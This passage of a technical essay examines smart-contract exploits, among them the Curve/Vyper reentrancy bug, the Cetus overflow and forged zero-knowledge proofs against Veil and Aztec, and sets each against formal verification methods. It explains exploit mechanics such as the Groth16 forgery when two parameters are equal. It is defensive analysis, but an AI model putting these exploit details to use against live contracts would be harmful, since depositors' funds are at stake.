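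According to the Vyper team's post-mortem, a theft required two conditions besides the broken lock. The contract had to call an untrusted party before it finished updating its records, and a second function with the same lock had to rely on those records. Curve's pools met both conditions because they paid out ether directly.

### The thefts and the bots that gave money back

Three of the pools traded ether against tokens meant to track its price, which the protocols JPEG'd, Metronome and Alchemix had issued. The fourth traded ether against CRV, Curve's own token. hjklvfr (2023), in *Several Liquidity Pools Exploited for Nearly $60 Million*, lists the losses:

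| Pool | Taken | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|
| pETH/ETH (JPEG'd) | 6,106.65 ether | $11.5 million |
| msETH/ETH (Metronome) | 866.55 ether | $1.6 million |
| alETH/ETH (Alchemix) | 7,258.7 ether and 4,821.55 alETH | $22.7 million |
| CRV/ETH (Curve) | 10,560.14 ether and 7,193,401 CRV | $23.7 million |

Other totals range from $52 million (Fortune, 2023) to $69 million (Rekt, *Curve, Vyper*). Rekt's total seems to include $11.5 million that Alchemix saved.

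The first attacker's attempt on the JPEG'd pool failed and a frontrunning bot took the money, according to CertiK's *Vyper Incident Analysis*. Today in the Markets' *Curve hacker behind $61M heist begins returning funds* (2023) reports that the bot's owner later returned most of the 6,106 ether to JPEG'd. Another bot, run by an anonymous trader called c0ffeebabe.eth, got ahead of attacks on the Metronome and CRV pools, and its owner returned $5.4 million to Curve. Fortune suggested this might have been luck, which is plausible because the bot copies profitable transactions without analyzing how they work. The two bots' owners voluntarily returned about a quarter of the total.

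People who did understand the bug were slower. Chen's group took 2 hours and 4 minutes to get from first suspicion to a list of vulnerable compiler versions. It published the list at about 16:00 UTC because rumors were already spreading, and had a working rescue exploit for the CRV pool by 18:00. Someone else robbed the pool at about 19:00. Three hours later, someone beat the group by ten minutes to 3,100 ether still in the pool. Whoever took it returned the money, so it was probably c0ffeebabe.eth. Chen estimates that another half hour could have saved $18 million and takes seriously the argument that the early announcement hurt the rescue.

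### Two years in the compiler

The fault came from an attempt to fix an earlier one. Vyper originally kept its locks at a fixed distance from a contract's variables. In version 0.2.9, the developers moved them next to the variables to save bytecode, so the compiler had to calculate where the variables ended. Two parts of the compiler calculated this differently. In version 0.2.14, the lock in a vault in the Yearn protocol ended up in the same slot as the vault's management fee. A user noticed because the vault's reentrancy tests failed, and the Vyper team withdrew the release.

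For version 0.2.15, released on July 21, 2021, the team put the locks in front of the variables so the two could no longer collide. While rewriting the code, they dropped a line that checked whether a lock's name already had a slot.

The next clue, the compiler's printout of a contract's storage layout, was easy to misread because it had only one entry for each lock name. Each new slot overwrote the entry for the previous one, so the printout showed a single lock and some unused slots. The developer who fixed this described it as "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug" that wasted space. Version 0.3.1, released on November 30, 2021, contained the full repair and a test in which one locked function calls another. Nobody warned the projects that had already deployed contracts, and those contracts kept the faulty bytecode until the attack 20 months later.

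Auditors who read Curve's source saw the same lock name above each function and had no reason to object. A test that re-entered the same function would have passed, because each function had its own working lock. Only a test that entered a second function while the first was still running could have exposed the bug. Vyper's test suite had no such test before version 0.3.1, even though a shared name serves only to protect several functions together.

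After the hack, the Vyper team announced a competitive audit of the newest compiler, bug bounties covering every version, and reviews by several firms of old versions still used by contracts holding large sums. It also planned a dedicated security engineer, a written specification of the language and formal verification of the compiler's output.

### Three places to put the proof

Let *P* be the set of behaviors that a specification allows. Carrying a proof about source code over to the contract that runs takes two steps:

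$$\text{behaviors(bytecode)} \subseteq \text{behaviors(source)} \subseteq P$$

A source-level proof establishes the second inclusion, that the source's behaviors lie in *P*. The Vyper bug broke the first, that the bytecode's behaviors are among the source's, because the bytecode allowed a nested deposit that the source forbade. One remedy is to prove directly that the bytecode's behaviors lie in *P*. Another is to prove the first inclusion once for every program the compiler accepts. A third is to check that inclusion separately for each compiled contract.

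**Proving properties of the bytecode.** In the 2026 experiment *evm-smith*, leonardoalt had Claude write a contract in bytecode, without a compiler, and prove it solvent in Lean. The 86-byte contract accepts ether, credits the sender with the same number of tokens and lets the sender exchange them back. The theorem states that the credited tokens never exceed the ether the contract holds, whatever other contracts do during a callback. The work took Claude 30 to 50 sessions and about 6,800 lines of Lean specific to this contract.

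A similar proof for a Curve pool would have failed, because it would have needed to show that nobody can enter `add_liquidity` during a withdrawal, and the lock in slot 0 was open. But verifying bytecode doesn't catch this bug if the tool assumes that external calls can't call back into the contract, as Certora's prover does by default for most unknown calls.

**Proving the compiler correct** requires mathematical definitions of both the source language and the EVM. Verifereum's *Vyper-HOL* defines a large part of Vyper in the proof assistant HOL4 and passes the main functional section of Vyper's test suite, apart from features it doesn't yet support. The project listed calls to other contracts and the reentrancy lock among those features, so a compiler proved correct against that definition could still have had the Curve bug. Cooper's *Formal Verification and the Holy Grail of Software Correctness*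 (2026) presented the model as the basis for a fully verified compiler, and Vyper's *Deep Verification* describes the compiler proof as still in development.

Paradigm has half of a verified compiler for Solidity. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* explains that Solidity's own compiler can first translate a program into Yul, a simpler intermediate language, and then into bytecode. AI agents wrote a replacement for the second step, called Solidus, and proved in Lean that its output always behaves like the Yul program, leaving aside details such as fees and memory layout. This took more than 1,700 hours of agent time, worth about $150,000. The bytecode was almost three times as long as the ordinary compiler's, which matters because Ethereum limits the size of deployed contracts. The replacement for the first step, from Solidity to Yul, had not been written yet.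 Yul code already contains the slot numbers, so a mistake like Vyper's would occur in that first step.

Coglio and McCarthy (2025) took a more gradual approach in *A Formalization of the Yul Language and Some Verified Yul Code Transformations*, verifying some of the transformations that the existing Solidity compiler applies to Yul.

**Checking each compilation.** Certora's experimental tool Concord takes two contracts and tries to prove that a function behaves the same in both. According to Certora's *Equivalence Checking*, it starts both versions from the same storage and input, then compares their return values, events, outgoing calls and final storage. If they differ, it prints an input that shows the difference. In *LEGO Grant Proposal*, Certora proposed using Concord on Lido, a protocol with billions of dollars in staked assets, to check that recompiling its contracts with a newer Solidity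 version would not change their behavior. Certora (2025) says that a prototype found a bug in the Vyper compiler.

Two compilers can produce equivalent output and both be wrong. Vyper 0.2.15 and 0.3.0 both gave every function its own lock, so Concord could have found their output equivalent. Comparing 0.3.0 with the repaired 0.3.1 would have exposed the bug, because when slot 0 is set and slot 2 is not, one version of `remove_liquidity` stops and the other continues. But the repair also moved the ordinary variables, and Concord needs both contracts to have the same storage layout. The counterexample that revealed the bug would therefore have been mixed in with many harmless ones.

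The refinement proofs by Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou avoid this problem because they compare bytecode with a written specification and its declared storage layout. One of their 35 contracts is a Curve lending vault written in Vyper. From a single prompt, an AI agent completed the specification in about an hour and the proof in a little over nine hours. The faulty bytecode in the 2023 hack could not have been proved to match a specification with one shared lock. But the agents also correct a draft specification when it disagrees with the bytecode. If an agent had "corrected" one lock into three, the proof would have succeeded, and a person reading the specification would have had to catch the error.

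### Compiler bugs in Solidity

Chen argues that the Curve hack doesn't call for formal verification, because a unit test could have caught the bug and proofs may be less useful for a relatively simple compiler that does little optimization. He is right about this bug, since the missing test was obvious. His argument is weaker for Solidity, whose compiler rewrites programs extensively to make them cheaper to run.

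In June 2022, John Toman of Certora reported a bug in one of these optimizations. Solidity's *Optimizer Bug Regarding Memory Side Effects of Inline Assembly* (2022) explains that version 0.8.13 added a step that deleted writes to memory if nothing in the same block of Yul code read them. This is safe when the block is the whole program, but Solidity programmers can insert small blocks of low-level code into an ordinary function. If one block stored the number 42 in memory and a later one read it, the optimizer could delete the write, and the function would return a different value. The Solidity team rated the bug as medium severity.

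Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's agents found another bug, which was already known, while writing specifications for two contracts. When a contract replaced a list in storage, the bytecode calculated where the old list ended. If that calculation overflowed, the contract left the old data in place. Random tests had missed the bug, but an agent found it by comparing the bytecode with the specification.

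The researchers recompiled one of the contracts with version 0.8.32, the first with a fix. That version still had a different bug, which the security firm Hexens reported in February 2026. According to daily.dev, versions 0.8.28 to 0.8.33 could mix up permanent storage with the temporary kind that Ethereum erases after each transaction. Code written to clear a temporary variable might erase the record of the contract's owner instead. The bug only affected contracts that cleared both kinds of variable, of the same type, through the newer compilation method, and Hexens' report led to the identification of just three that had been deployed. A developer who upgrades to avoid one compiler bug may get another, but a proof about the final bytecode holds regardless of which compiler produced it.

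### What a bytecode proof still trusts

Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the EVM, while validators run ordinary software. leonardoalt, like Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, built on a Lean model by the company Nethermind. Nethermind's *How We Formalized Ethereum Execution* (2026) reports that the model passed 22,330 of 22,332 official tests. Where the tests contradicted Ethereum's written definition, the team sensibly followed the tests, since the software on the network has to pass them too. But tests only cover chosen cases. The memory error that stalled two of Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou's proofs was in their extended version of this model. A second, independent model would help expose such errors. Card and Marmsoler have built one in another proof assistant and run it on 25,000 official tests (*Isabelle/EVM*, 2026).

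The proof checker can also be wrong. Lean normally checks each step with a small core program, but that program runs out of memory on the long byte sequences in real contracts. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou therefore let Lean compile some calculations, run them outside the core program and accept the results. This means their proofs rely on Lean's compiler being correct, although they don't rely on the Solidity or Vyper compiler.

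leonardoalt's theorem also makes assumptions about the blockchain, including that the 86 bytes are installed at the contract's address and that no newly created contract can receive the same address. The theorem covers only transactions that succeed. A contract that accepted deposits and rejected every withdrawal would satisfy it, since the ether would always cover the tokens.

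## The 2025 Cetus hack and languages designed for verification

Ethereum's languages contributed to the reentrancy in The DAO and the overflow in Truebit, because a payment could run a stranger's code and an addition could wrap around without an error. Some newer languages rule out such mistakes by design, including Move, which Facebook introduced in 2019 for its Diem blockchain project and which the blockchains Aptos and Sui now use. On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui written in Move. BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) calls it the largest DeFi hack of that year.

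### Coins that a program cannot copy

In a Solidity bank contract, a customer's credit is a number in a table, and the programmer has to keep the table consistent with the money the contract holds. In Move, a coin is a value that a program can store or pass to a function but can't copy or discard. If a function receives a coin and neither stores it nor passes it on, Sui or Aptos rejects the program. Only the module (Move's unit of code, roughly a contract) that defines a type of coin can create or destroy those coins.

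Blackshear, Dill and colleagues (2020), in *Resources*, proved that Move bytecode conserves resource values. The theorem doesn't cover the numbers stored inside them. In their example, a bank takes a coin and returns a credit that records the amount. If the programmer recorded ten times the deposit, Move would accept the program, because the bank's module can create credits for any amount.

Move's original design also requires the target of every call to be known at compile time, and transferring a coin runs none of the recipient's code, so an attack like the one on The DAO is impossible. Aptos has since relaxed this rule by letting programs store functions and call them later. G2MU and Matviiva warn in *Move Smart Contract Security Guide* that such a function can call back into a module that is still running.

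Arithmetic is stricter too. If the result of an addition, subtraction or multiplication doesn't fit the number type, the transaction aborts.

The bytecode verifier checks the rules on types and coins before any code runs. Zellic's *The Billion Dollar Move Bug* describes a critical flaw in a component that every Move implementation shared, which would have let attackers bypass some of these checks. The proof by Blackshear and colleagues could not have revealed the flaw because they modeled a machine that checks the rules as it runs. Real implementations can skip those runtime checks because they rely on the verifier.

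### A specification for the Move Prover

Move's designers developed a prover alongside the language. Dill, Grieskamp and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Reliable Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with the Move Prover*, give an example that, slightly shortened, reads:

```
spec transfer {
    aborts_if from == to;
    aborts_if bal(from) < amount;
    aborts_if bal(to) + amount > MAX_U64;
    ensures bal(from) == old(bal(from)) - amount;
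    ensures bal(to) == old(bal(to)) + amount;
}
```

Here `bal` is an account's balance, `old` means its value before the call, and `MAX_U64` is the largest number a balance can hold. The transfer must fail if any of the `aborts_if` conditions holds, and only then. If it succeeds, the `ensures` conditions must be true. A proof therefore shows that every valid payment goes through and moves exactly the right amount. Ruling out a change to a third person's balance would take another line.

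The first line excludes self-transfers, the case in which the faulty token doubles Alice's balance. If the developer removed that line and the matching check in the code, the prover would return a self-transfer as a counterexample, because one balance can't both fall and rise by the same amount. The prover would reject the code even if it handled self-transfers correctly, so the developer would have to specify that case separately.

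The prover found several errors in the original example. One function could abort for a reason missing from the specification, and the code did not enforce two invariants: a minimum balance and a limit on how far a balance could fall in one step.

Move makes such proofs easier by allowing only one writable reference to a piece of data at a time, so the prover never has to check whether two names refer to the same record. In 2021 the prover could check the whole Diem framework, about 8,800 lines of code with 6,500 lines of specifications, in a few minutes. Developers could not merge a change until it passed. Diem never launched, but Aptos uses the prover on its core contracts.

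*Formal verification in Solidity and Move* (Bartoletti, Crafa and Lipparini, 2025) compared the Move Prover with the Certora Prover on 66 properties of three small contracts. One property was that a bank holds enough money to cover all its credits. This needs no proof in Move if the credits are themselves coins, but in Solidity it requires reasoning about an unlimited number of customers. However, Certora's specification language could express more, including rules about several transactions in a row, such as the round-trip rule that Balancer was missing.

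*Formal Verification of Imperative First-Class Functions in Move* (Grieskamp, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has since added a way to refer to intermediate states, which should narrow that gap. Its main example is an exchange pool with a replaceable pricing function. The specification requires, among other things, that the function never aborts, never pays out more than the pool's reserve and never lowers the product of the reserves. The prover verified a simple constant-product formula without help but rejected a version with a fee because that version could abort. The team expects harder pricing functions to need substantial hints or unproved assumptions.

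### One unit of deposit, 10³⁴ units of liquidity

Cetus lets depositors choose the range of prices at which their money is available for trading. The size of a position is a number *L*, called its liquidity. For a range above the current price, the depositor has to supply only one of the pool's two tokens, in the amount

$$a = \frac{L\,(s_1 - s_0)\cdot 2^{64}}{s_0\,s_1}$$

where *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the square roots of the lowest and highest prices, scaled up by 2⁶⁴ so that the contract can store them as whole numbers.

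To multiply by 2⁶⁴, the contract shifted a 256-bit number 64 binary places to the left. This works only for numbers below 2¹⁹². For anything larger, the top digits fall off the end. A function in integer-mate, a mathematical library that Cetus used, was supposed to detect this. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) reproduces the faulty check, and ChainCatcher describes the repair:

```
// Faulty
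mask = 0xffffffffffffffff << 192      // 2^256 - 2^192
if (n > mask) report overflow
else          return n << 64

// Repaired
mask = 1 << 192                       // 2^192
if (n >= mask) report overflow
else           return n << 64
```

The same mistake is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, which go up to 255, and a shift of two places, which multiplies by 4. The correct limit is 64, but the faulty formula gives 192, so 65 passes the check and 65 × 4 = 260 wraps around to 4. With full-size numbers, the faulty check caught only about one in 18 quintillion of the numbers it should have rejected.

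In the transaction that Dedaub examined, the attacker first borrowed about 10 million haSUI, a token that represents staked SUI (Sui's own currency), and used it to push the pool's price below the chosen range. The calculation for the new position then went as follows:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Liquidity requested, *L* | about 1.04 × 10³⁴ |
| *s*₁ − *s*₀ | about 6.06 × 10²³ |
| Their product | just above 2¹⁹², or 6.28 × 10⁵⁷ |
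| Deposit without the truncation | about 3.2 × 10²⁵ units |
| Deposit the contract asked for | 1 unit |

The shift cut off the leading digit of the product and left a tiny remainder, which the division rounded up to 1. The attacker paid one unit, withdrew real tokens against the enormous position, repaid the loan and kept about 5.7 million SUI. They then repeated the attack on other pools. The divisor here was about 3.7 × 10⁵¹, although Rekt's *Cetus* attributes the exploit to a division by almost zero.

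### Why Move and the auditors missed it

Move's overflow protection doesn't extend to shifts. According to Move Book's *The Move Reference*, a left shift aborts if the shift distance is too large, but not if bits are lost. Had the library multiplied by 2⁶⁴ instead of shifting, Move would have aborted the transaction even without the library's check.

The theft did not break the rule against copying coins, because all the attacker's tokens came out of the pool. The false number was the position's liquidity, which Cetus's own module calculated, just as a bank calculates the amount it credits to an account.

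The auditing firm OtterSec had found a closely related problem in early 2023, in the version of Cetus for Aptos. The code shifted a number without any check, and adding the one OtterSec recommended fixed the Aptos version. A couple of months later the developers moved the code to Sui, which had built-in 256-bit numbers, and the new version of the check had the wrong limit. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui contracts without finding the bug. Dedaub thinks the library may have been outside their scope. It was outside the scope of Zellic's April 2025 audit, Zellic told Rekt.

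The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library* reports that Cetus later admitted it had misplaced its trust in repeated audits and the library's wide use. Cetus's pools stayed open for up to 30 minutes after the attack began, though Sui's validators then froze about $162 million of the stolen funds.

The missing specification would have fitted on one line, stating that if the function reports no overflow, its result must equal *n* × 2⁶⁴. Numbers in Move specifications have no size limit, so this product can't wrap around in the specification. One counterexample is *n* = 2¹⁹², for which the faulty function returns 0 and reports no overflow. A fuzzer that tested the function by itself and compared its results with exact arithmetic could have found the bug just as easily, because nearly every random 256-bit number triggers it.

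Neither Dedaub nor BlockSec mentions any attempt at a proof, and few tools for one existed. According to Kuna Labs' *Sui Prover*, a developer's account, no prover was available on Sui in late 2022. The security company Asymptotic built one for its own audits and later released it publicly.

Verichains' *Multiple Sui Projects Previously Exposed to Critical Math Bug* reports a scan of contracts across Sui, which found the faulty function in three other projects that shared the library, Kriya, FlowX and Turbos. Turbos had the function in its deployed code but never called it. In August 2025, an audit by Asymptotic found another mistake in the library, in a function meant to let additions wrap around safely. Move Maverick's *Low Findings* lists it as low severity because the function aborted instead of returning a wrong number.

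### Scilla: finish first, then send

The language Scilla, introduced in *Scilla* (2018), treats a contract as a communicating automaton, a machine that waits in some state until a message arrives, then updates its records and may send messages of its own. The language separates computation from communication, and its type system requires a contract to finish changing its records before it sends anything. That order would have protected the pot of 100 ether from reentrant withdrawals.

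The separation also simplifies proofs, since nothing outside the contract can interfere halfway through a step. The designers translated a contract into the proof assistant Coq and proved both safety and liveness properties. Safety properties rule out bad states, such as the contract owing more than it holds, and liveness properties guarantee that something eventually happens, such as a refund. Many specifications omit liveness, including the solvency theorem for leonardoalt's 86-byte contract.

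Scilla still represents credits as numbers in a table, so a programmer could add a deposit twice, or read both balances too early and recreate the faulty token. Blackshear and colleagues also point out a new kind of mistake. Scilla has one command for sending a message to a contract and another for announcing an event to outside observers, and if a programmer accidentally attaches money to the second, it is destroyed. Programmers have made this mistake in practice, and Scilla has an analysis tool to help detect it.

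### Plutus: approving a transaction

Cardano, the blockchain that uses the language Plutus, keeps money in separate parcels called outputs. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) explains that each output has a lock, which can be a key, a simple script or a Plutus contract. A transaction consumes whole outputs and creates new ones, and the contract only allows or rejects it. To withdraw 10 coins from an output of 100, a customer submits a transaction that replaces it with two outputs, one with 10 coins for the customer and one with 90 under the old lock. The contract checks these amounts before allowing the transaction.

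A Plutus script never calls another program, so an attacker can't re-enter it partway through. Users also know what a transaction will do before they submit it. If someone else consumes an output the transaction spends, the transaction fails instead of going through at a different price. Plutus integers have no fixed size, so multiplying one by 2⁶⁴ can't cut off its top digits.

Other errors take their place, such as what developers call double satisfaction. Suppose two outputs can each be spent if the transaction pays Alice 10 coins. Someone can spend both in one transaction and pay her 10 coins only once, because that payment meets both conditions. *UTxO- vs account-based smart contract blockchain programming paradigms* (Brünjes and Gabbay, 2020) implements the same contract in Solidity and Plutus to study which errors each platform naturally leads to.

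Most of the formal work on Cardano concerns the platform. *Verification of Bitcoin Script in Agda using Weakest Preconditions for Access Control* (2022) describes earlier research that formalized the output model, including custom tokens, in the proof assistant Agda. A 2024 specification of Cardano's ledger is also written in Agda. Theorems about such models apply to every contract on the ledger, but they can't establish that a particular contract requires the right payment.

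Scilla and Plutus contracts hold far less money than Ethereum's, so attackers have less reason to examine them. Even a long period without a major theft would be weak evidence that the languages are safer.

### How much risk a language removes

*Comparing Smart Contract Paradigms* (Vaccargiu, Pinna et al., 2026) examined 12 contracts that one team had written in both Solidity and Move. Explicit security checks took up 16.8% of the lines in Solidity and 6.7% in Move, a 60% reduction, partly because the Move versions were 47% longer. The average number of checks per contract fell by less, from 6.0 to 3.8. Needing fewer checks is a real advantage because a programmer can't forget a check that the language makes unnecessary. However, the study didn't count bugs, and the Solidity contracts averaged only 34 lines.

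Audits of larger projects still find mistakes that Move's type system can't recognize. G2MU and Matviiva cite a database of 1,141 findings from more than 200 audit reports on Move code, over 54% of which concerned such mistakes, namely business logic errors, unchecked inputs or wrong calculations. Automated counts are less informative. The tool presented in *MoveScanner* (Luo, Li and Li, 2025) flagged 2,882 potential vulnerabilities in 137 modules. Missing limits on arithmetic were among the most common, but most of the resulting overflows in Move abort the transaction, so nothing is stolen.

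Thefts on Sui have continued. In October 2025, Typus Finance lost about $3.4 million because a function that set prices didn't check who was calling it. In January 2026, attackers exploited Pawtato Finance, a gaming platform. OpenZeppelin's *The Notorious Bug Digest #8* traces that attack to an unused parameter that left a permission check open.

Move as first designed would have prevented the reentrant calls that cost The DAO and Curve's pools about $60 million each. It would not have prevented the thefts that exploited Balancer's rounding, Euler's missing health check or Resupply's zero exchange rate, and it did not prevent the Cetus hack. Those four thefts cost about $550 million. These six cases are prominent, not a random sample, but they suggest that a better language does not remove most of the risk.

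The stronger case for Move is that it leaves less to prove. Kuna Labs' developer worried that rounding errors might let someone drain a vault he was writing for Sui. He worked with Asymptotic to obtain proofs for the vault's functions, including one that issuing new shares never lowers the value of existing ones, a kind of rule that Balancer's 2022 specification lacked.

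## The 2026 Aztec Connect hacks and the verification of zero-knowledge circuits

On June 14, 2026, an attacker took about $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a private payment service on Ethereum that its developers had retired. Three days later, someone took a similar sum from an older Aztec service. Both services released money to anyone who supplied a valid zero-knowledge proof. In the first theft, the contract relied on a number that the proof did not cover. In the second, the system of equations that the proof was about was missing an equation.

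### Rollups, circuits and witnesses

A zero-knowledge rollup is a blockchain that runs its own transactions and settles them on another chain, usually Ethereum. Users' deposits stay in a contract on Ethereum, which has to confirm the new balances without rerunning every transaction. A computer called the prover runs the transactions and produces a short proof that the new balances follow from the old ones. The contract checks the proof, which takes far less work. Starknet, one such rollup, held about $400 million in July 2026. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) explains that these proofs are Starknet's only guarantee against theft of that money.

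Developers express the computation as a circuit, which is a system of equations. A witness is a full set of values that solves the equations, including private data and intermediate results. The contract receives only a few of these values, the public inputs, and can compare them with its own records. A proof establishes that the prover has a witness that solves every equation and matches the public inputs. If the equations allow more than one value for a variable, the prover can choose which to use.

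A proof system is sound if nobody can get the verifier to accept a false statement, and complete if every true statement has a proof that the verifier will accept. A missing constraint is an equation that soundness requires but the circuit lacks.

### A circuit with one equation too few

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives a small circuit that should output 1 if its input is zero and 0 otherwise:

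$$\text{out} = 1 - \text{in}\cdot\text{inv} \qquad\qquad \text{in}\cdot\text{out} = 0$$

The prover supplies the helper value inv. Circuits calculate with remainders modulo a large prime, so every number except 0 has an exact inverse, and an honest prover sets inv to 1/in when the input is not 0. The first equation forces the output to be 1 if the input is 0, and the second forces it to be 0 if the input is a nonzero number such as 5.

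| Input 5 | inv | out | First equation | Second equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prover | 1/5 | 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Dishonest prover | 0 | 1 | Holds | Fails |

Without the second equation, the dishonest prover can produce any output *y* by setting inv = (1 − *y*)/5. If a lender used this circuit to check that a debt was zero, a borrower who owed 5 could prove that they owed nothing.

Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem, because the software that fills in the witness would still calculate 1/5 and get the right answer. In Circom, a popular language for circuits, one symbol only assigns a value, while a similar one also adds the equation. In 2019, a mistake of this type in Circom's standard library could have let someone drain Tornado Cash, according to zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*.

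### Two proof systems without their last setup step

The first known exploits of live circuits targeted Veil, a privacy pool, and Foom, a lottery, in February 2026. Both used Groth16, a proof system whose public parameters participants generate from secret random numbers in two phases. The software both projects used starts by giving two of the parameters, γ and δ, the same placeholder value. The second phase randomizes δ. Both projects had skipped it, and the exploits relied on this omission rather than on a missing equation.

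A Groth16 proof consists of three points, *A*, *B* and *C*, on elliptic curves, where points can be added like numbers. The contract accepts it if

$$e(A,B) = e(\alpha,\beta)\cdot e(X,\gamma)\cdot e(C,\delta)$$

Here α and β are further public parameters, and the contract calculates *X* from the public inputs. The function *e* turns sums into products, so that *e*(*P* + *Q*, *R*) = *e*(*P*, *R*) · *e*(*Q*, *R*). If γ = δ, a forger can choose *C* = −*X*, and the last two factors cancel. Copying *A* = α and *B* = β from the public parameters makes the rest of the equation hold. The forger can therefore produce a valid-looking proof of any statement without a witness.

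An attacker emptied Veil by forging 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether each. The total was 2.9 ether, or about $5,000, although zkSecurity's own summary puts the loss at 5 ether. Rescuers used the same method to take about $1.5 million out of Foom before a thief could.

Proving either circuit correct would not have helped, because the fault was in the deployed parameters. Checking that two published numbers differed would have caught it. zkSecurity acknowledges that its own audits often excluded deployment and says it will now insist on reviewing it.

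### Aztec Connect: a number outside the proof

In May 2026, a month before the Aztec thefts, zkSecurity wrote in *On ZK Security, ZK Summit, and a Decade of Progress* that it was still waiting for the first malicious million-dollar exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol.

To deposit into Aztec Connect, a user first paid the Ethereum contract, which recorded the payment as pending. A later batch of transactions credited the user's private balance, and the contract canceled the pending amount. BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) explains that the circuit enforced the correct number of transactions in each batch but did not make that number a public input. The contract read a number from data submitted alongside the proof, and nothing ensured that the two numbers matched.

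The attacker submitted batches of two transactions, a harmless one followed by a deposit, and told the contract there was only one. The proof credited the deposit, but the contract stopped after the first transaction and never checked that anyone had paid. According to Rekt's *Aztec Connect*, seven batches created balances in seven assets and seven more withdrew them, all within one Ethereum transaction. The next day, a second wallet exploited the same flaw for another $88,000.

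Verifying the circuit alone could have missed this, since the circuit's count was right. The missing property, that the contract must settle exactly the transactions the proof credits, involves both the circuit and the contract.

The developers had opened proof submission to everyone in an upgrade on April 10, 2024, which let any user exploit the flaw. Aztec Labs, the company behind the service, gave up its administrative keys that month, so it could not intervene in 2026. In 2023, when it still had the keys, it paid a $450,000 bounty for another critical flaw in the same code and fixed it.

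### The older rollup: a missing equality

Chaliasos attributes both thefts to Aztec Connect, but Rekt's *Aztec Bridge* identifies the second target as a separate payments rollup from 2021. That rollup had an "escape hatch" that let users withdraw if its operator stopped working.

The rollup kept its records in a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of records into one number, the root. Changing a record changes the root. To withdraw, a user had to prove that their money was recorded in the tree whose root the contract had stored. As BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026) explains, the circuit used two separate variables for that root:

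$$\text{record} \in \text{tree}(r_1) \qquad\qquad r_2 = \text{root stored by the contract}$$

It did not require *r*₁ = *r*₂. The attacker built a tree of fake records and used its root as *r*₁ and the real root as *r*₂. Both checks passed, and the attacker took 1,158 ether, 150,000 Dai and a small amount of tokenized bitcoin in three withdrawals.

Trying to prove the circuit sound would have exposed this bug, because without the missing equation nobody can show that the record is in the contract's tree. But verifying the current code would have missed it, because the developers had already deleted the faulty circuit from their code, even though the deployed contract still held the key for checking that circuit's proofs.

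### Searching for a second answer

One automatic method looks for an input that allows two outputs. Let *F*(*x*, *w*, *y*) mean that input *x*, hidden values *w* and output *y* solve all the circuit's equations. The tool looks for a solution to

$$F(x,w,y)\;\wedge\;F(x,w',y')\;\wedge\;y\neq y'$$

In the faulty zero test, outputs 0 and 1 both satisfy the constraints when *x* = 5. Picus, a tool from Veridise, automates the search for such under-constrained outputs. *ZKsync Airbender* (Pailoor, Dominguez and Neal, 2026) reports that Veridise used Picus together with fuzzing on a system called Airbender.

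Like the test for harmless callbacks, this method doesn't require anyone to specify what the program is for. However, a circuit that always outputs 0 also passes, since it never allows a second answer. The method also fits Aztec's escape hatch poorly, because the prover supplied both roots and neither was an output calculated from the other.

Clean, a framework from zkSecurity, requires a specification. A developer writes the circuit in Lean and proves that it is sound and complete. For the zero test, the soundness proof has to cover every value of inv that a dishonest prover might choose, so it can't succeed without the second equation. The proof would also fail for a circuit that always outputs 0.

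### Verifying a whole processor

Most developers would rather not write circuits. With a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, they can write an ordinary program, which a compiler turns into instructions for a processor design called RISC-V. The zkVM then proves that the program ran correctly. The zkVM's developers write circuits for the instructions, and applications reuse them. A typical theorem about these circuits states that if values solve the circuit for an addition, the registers change exactly as the official RISC-V specification requires.

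Axiom, which develops the zkVM OpenVM, reports such proofs for all 45 instructions in its version of RISC-V, including proofs of memory consistency. The work uncovered no circuit bugs. In August 2026, Axiom added proofs for two widely used hash functions, Keccak and SHA-2. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote the proofs, with an automatic check that they hadn't altered the theorems. People still had to review the specifications and the translation of the circuits into Lean.

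A zkVM becomes a zkEVM when it runs a program that executes Ethereum transactions. Even if the zkVM executes RISC-V instructions correctly, the program may not follow Ethereum's rules, so it needs its own proof. In an experiment described on zkSecurity's blog, Hirai had AI agents write the program's RISC-V instructions without a compiler and prove them correct in Lean. One example was the EVM's addition of 256-bit numbers.

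### The Ethereum Foundation's project in late 2026

The foundation wants validators to check a proof of each block instead of executing it again. Its Verified zkEVM project, a $20 million initiative led by Alexander Hicks, aims for bug-free systems by 2027, according to zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast*. The proofs so far, by the project's participants and by zkVM developers, cover only some of the parts:

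| Part | State |
|---|---|
| Soundness of instruction circuits | Proved for OpenVM's 45 instructions, and for 51 of the 62 claimed for the zkVM SP1 Hypercube as of May 2026 |
| Hash circuits | Keccak and SHA-2 proved for OpenVM |
| Completeness | Mostly outside the proofs |
| Program that executes blocks, provers and verifiers | Formal verification planned in the *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* |
| Recursion, which combines many proofs into one | Each team's design still needed documenting in December 2025 |

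One reason for the gaps is that the designs keep changing. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) expected verification to reach its full potential only after the designs settled, and Hicks (2026) described the target as a "large, complex, and unstable stack". The unproved parts also have bugs. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reported that one of SP1's verifiers could accept invalid proofs. No theorem about instruction circuits would catch this flaw.

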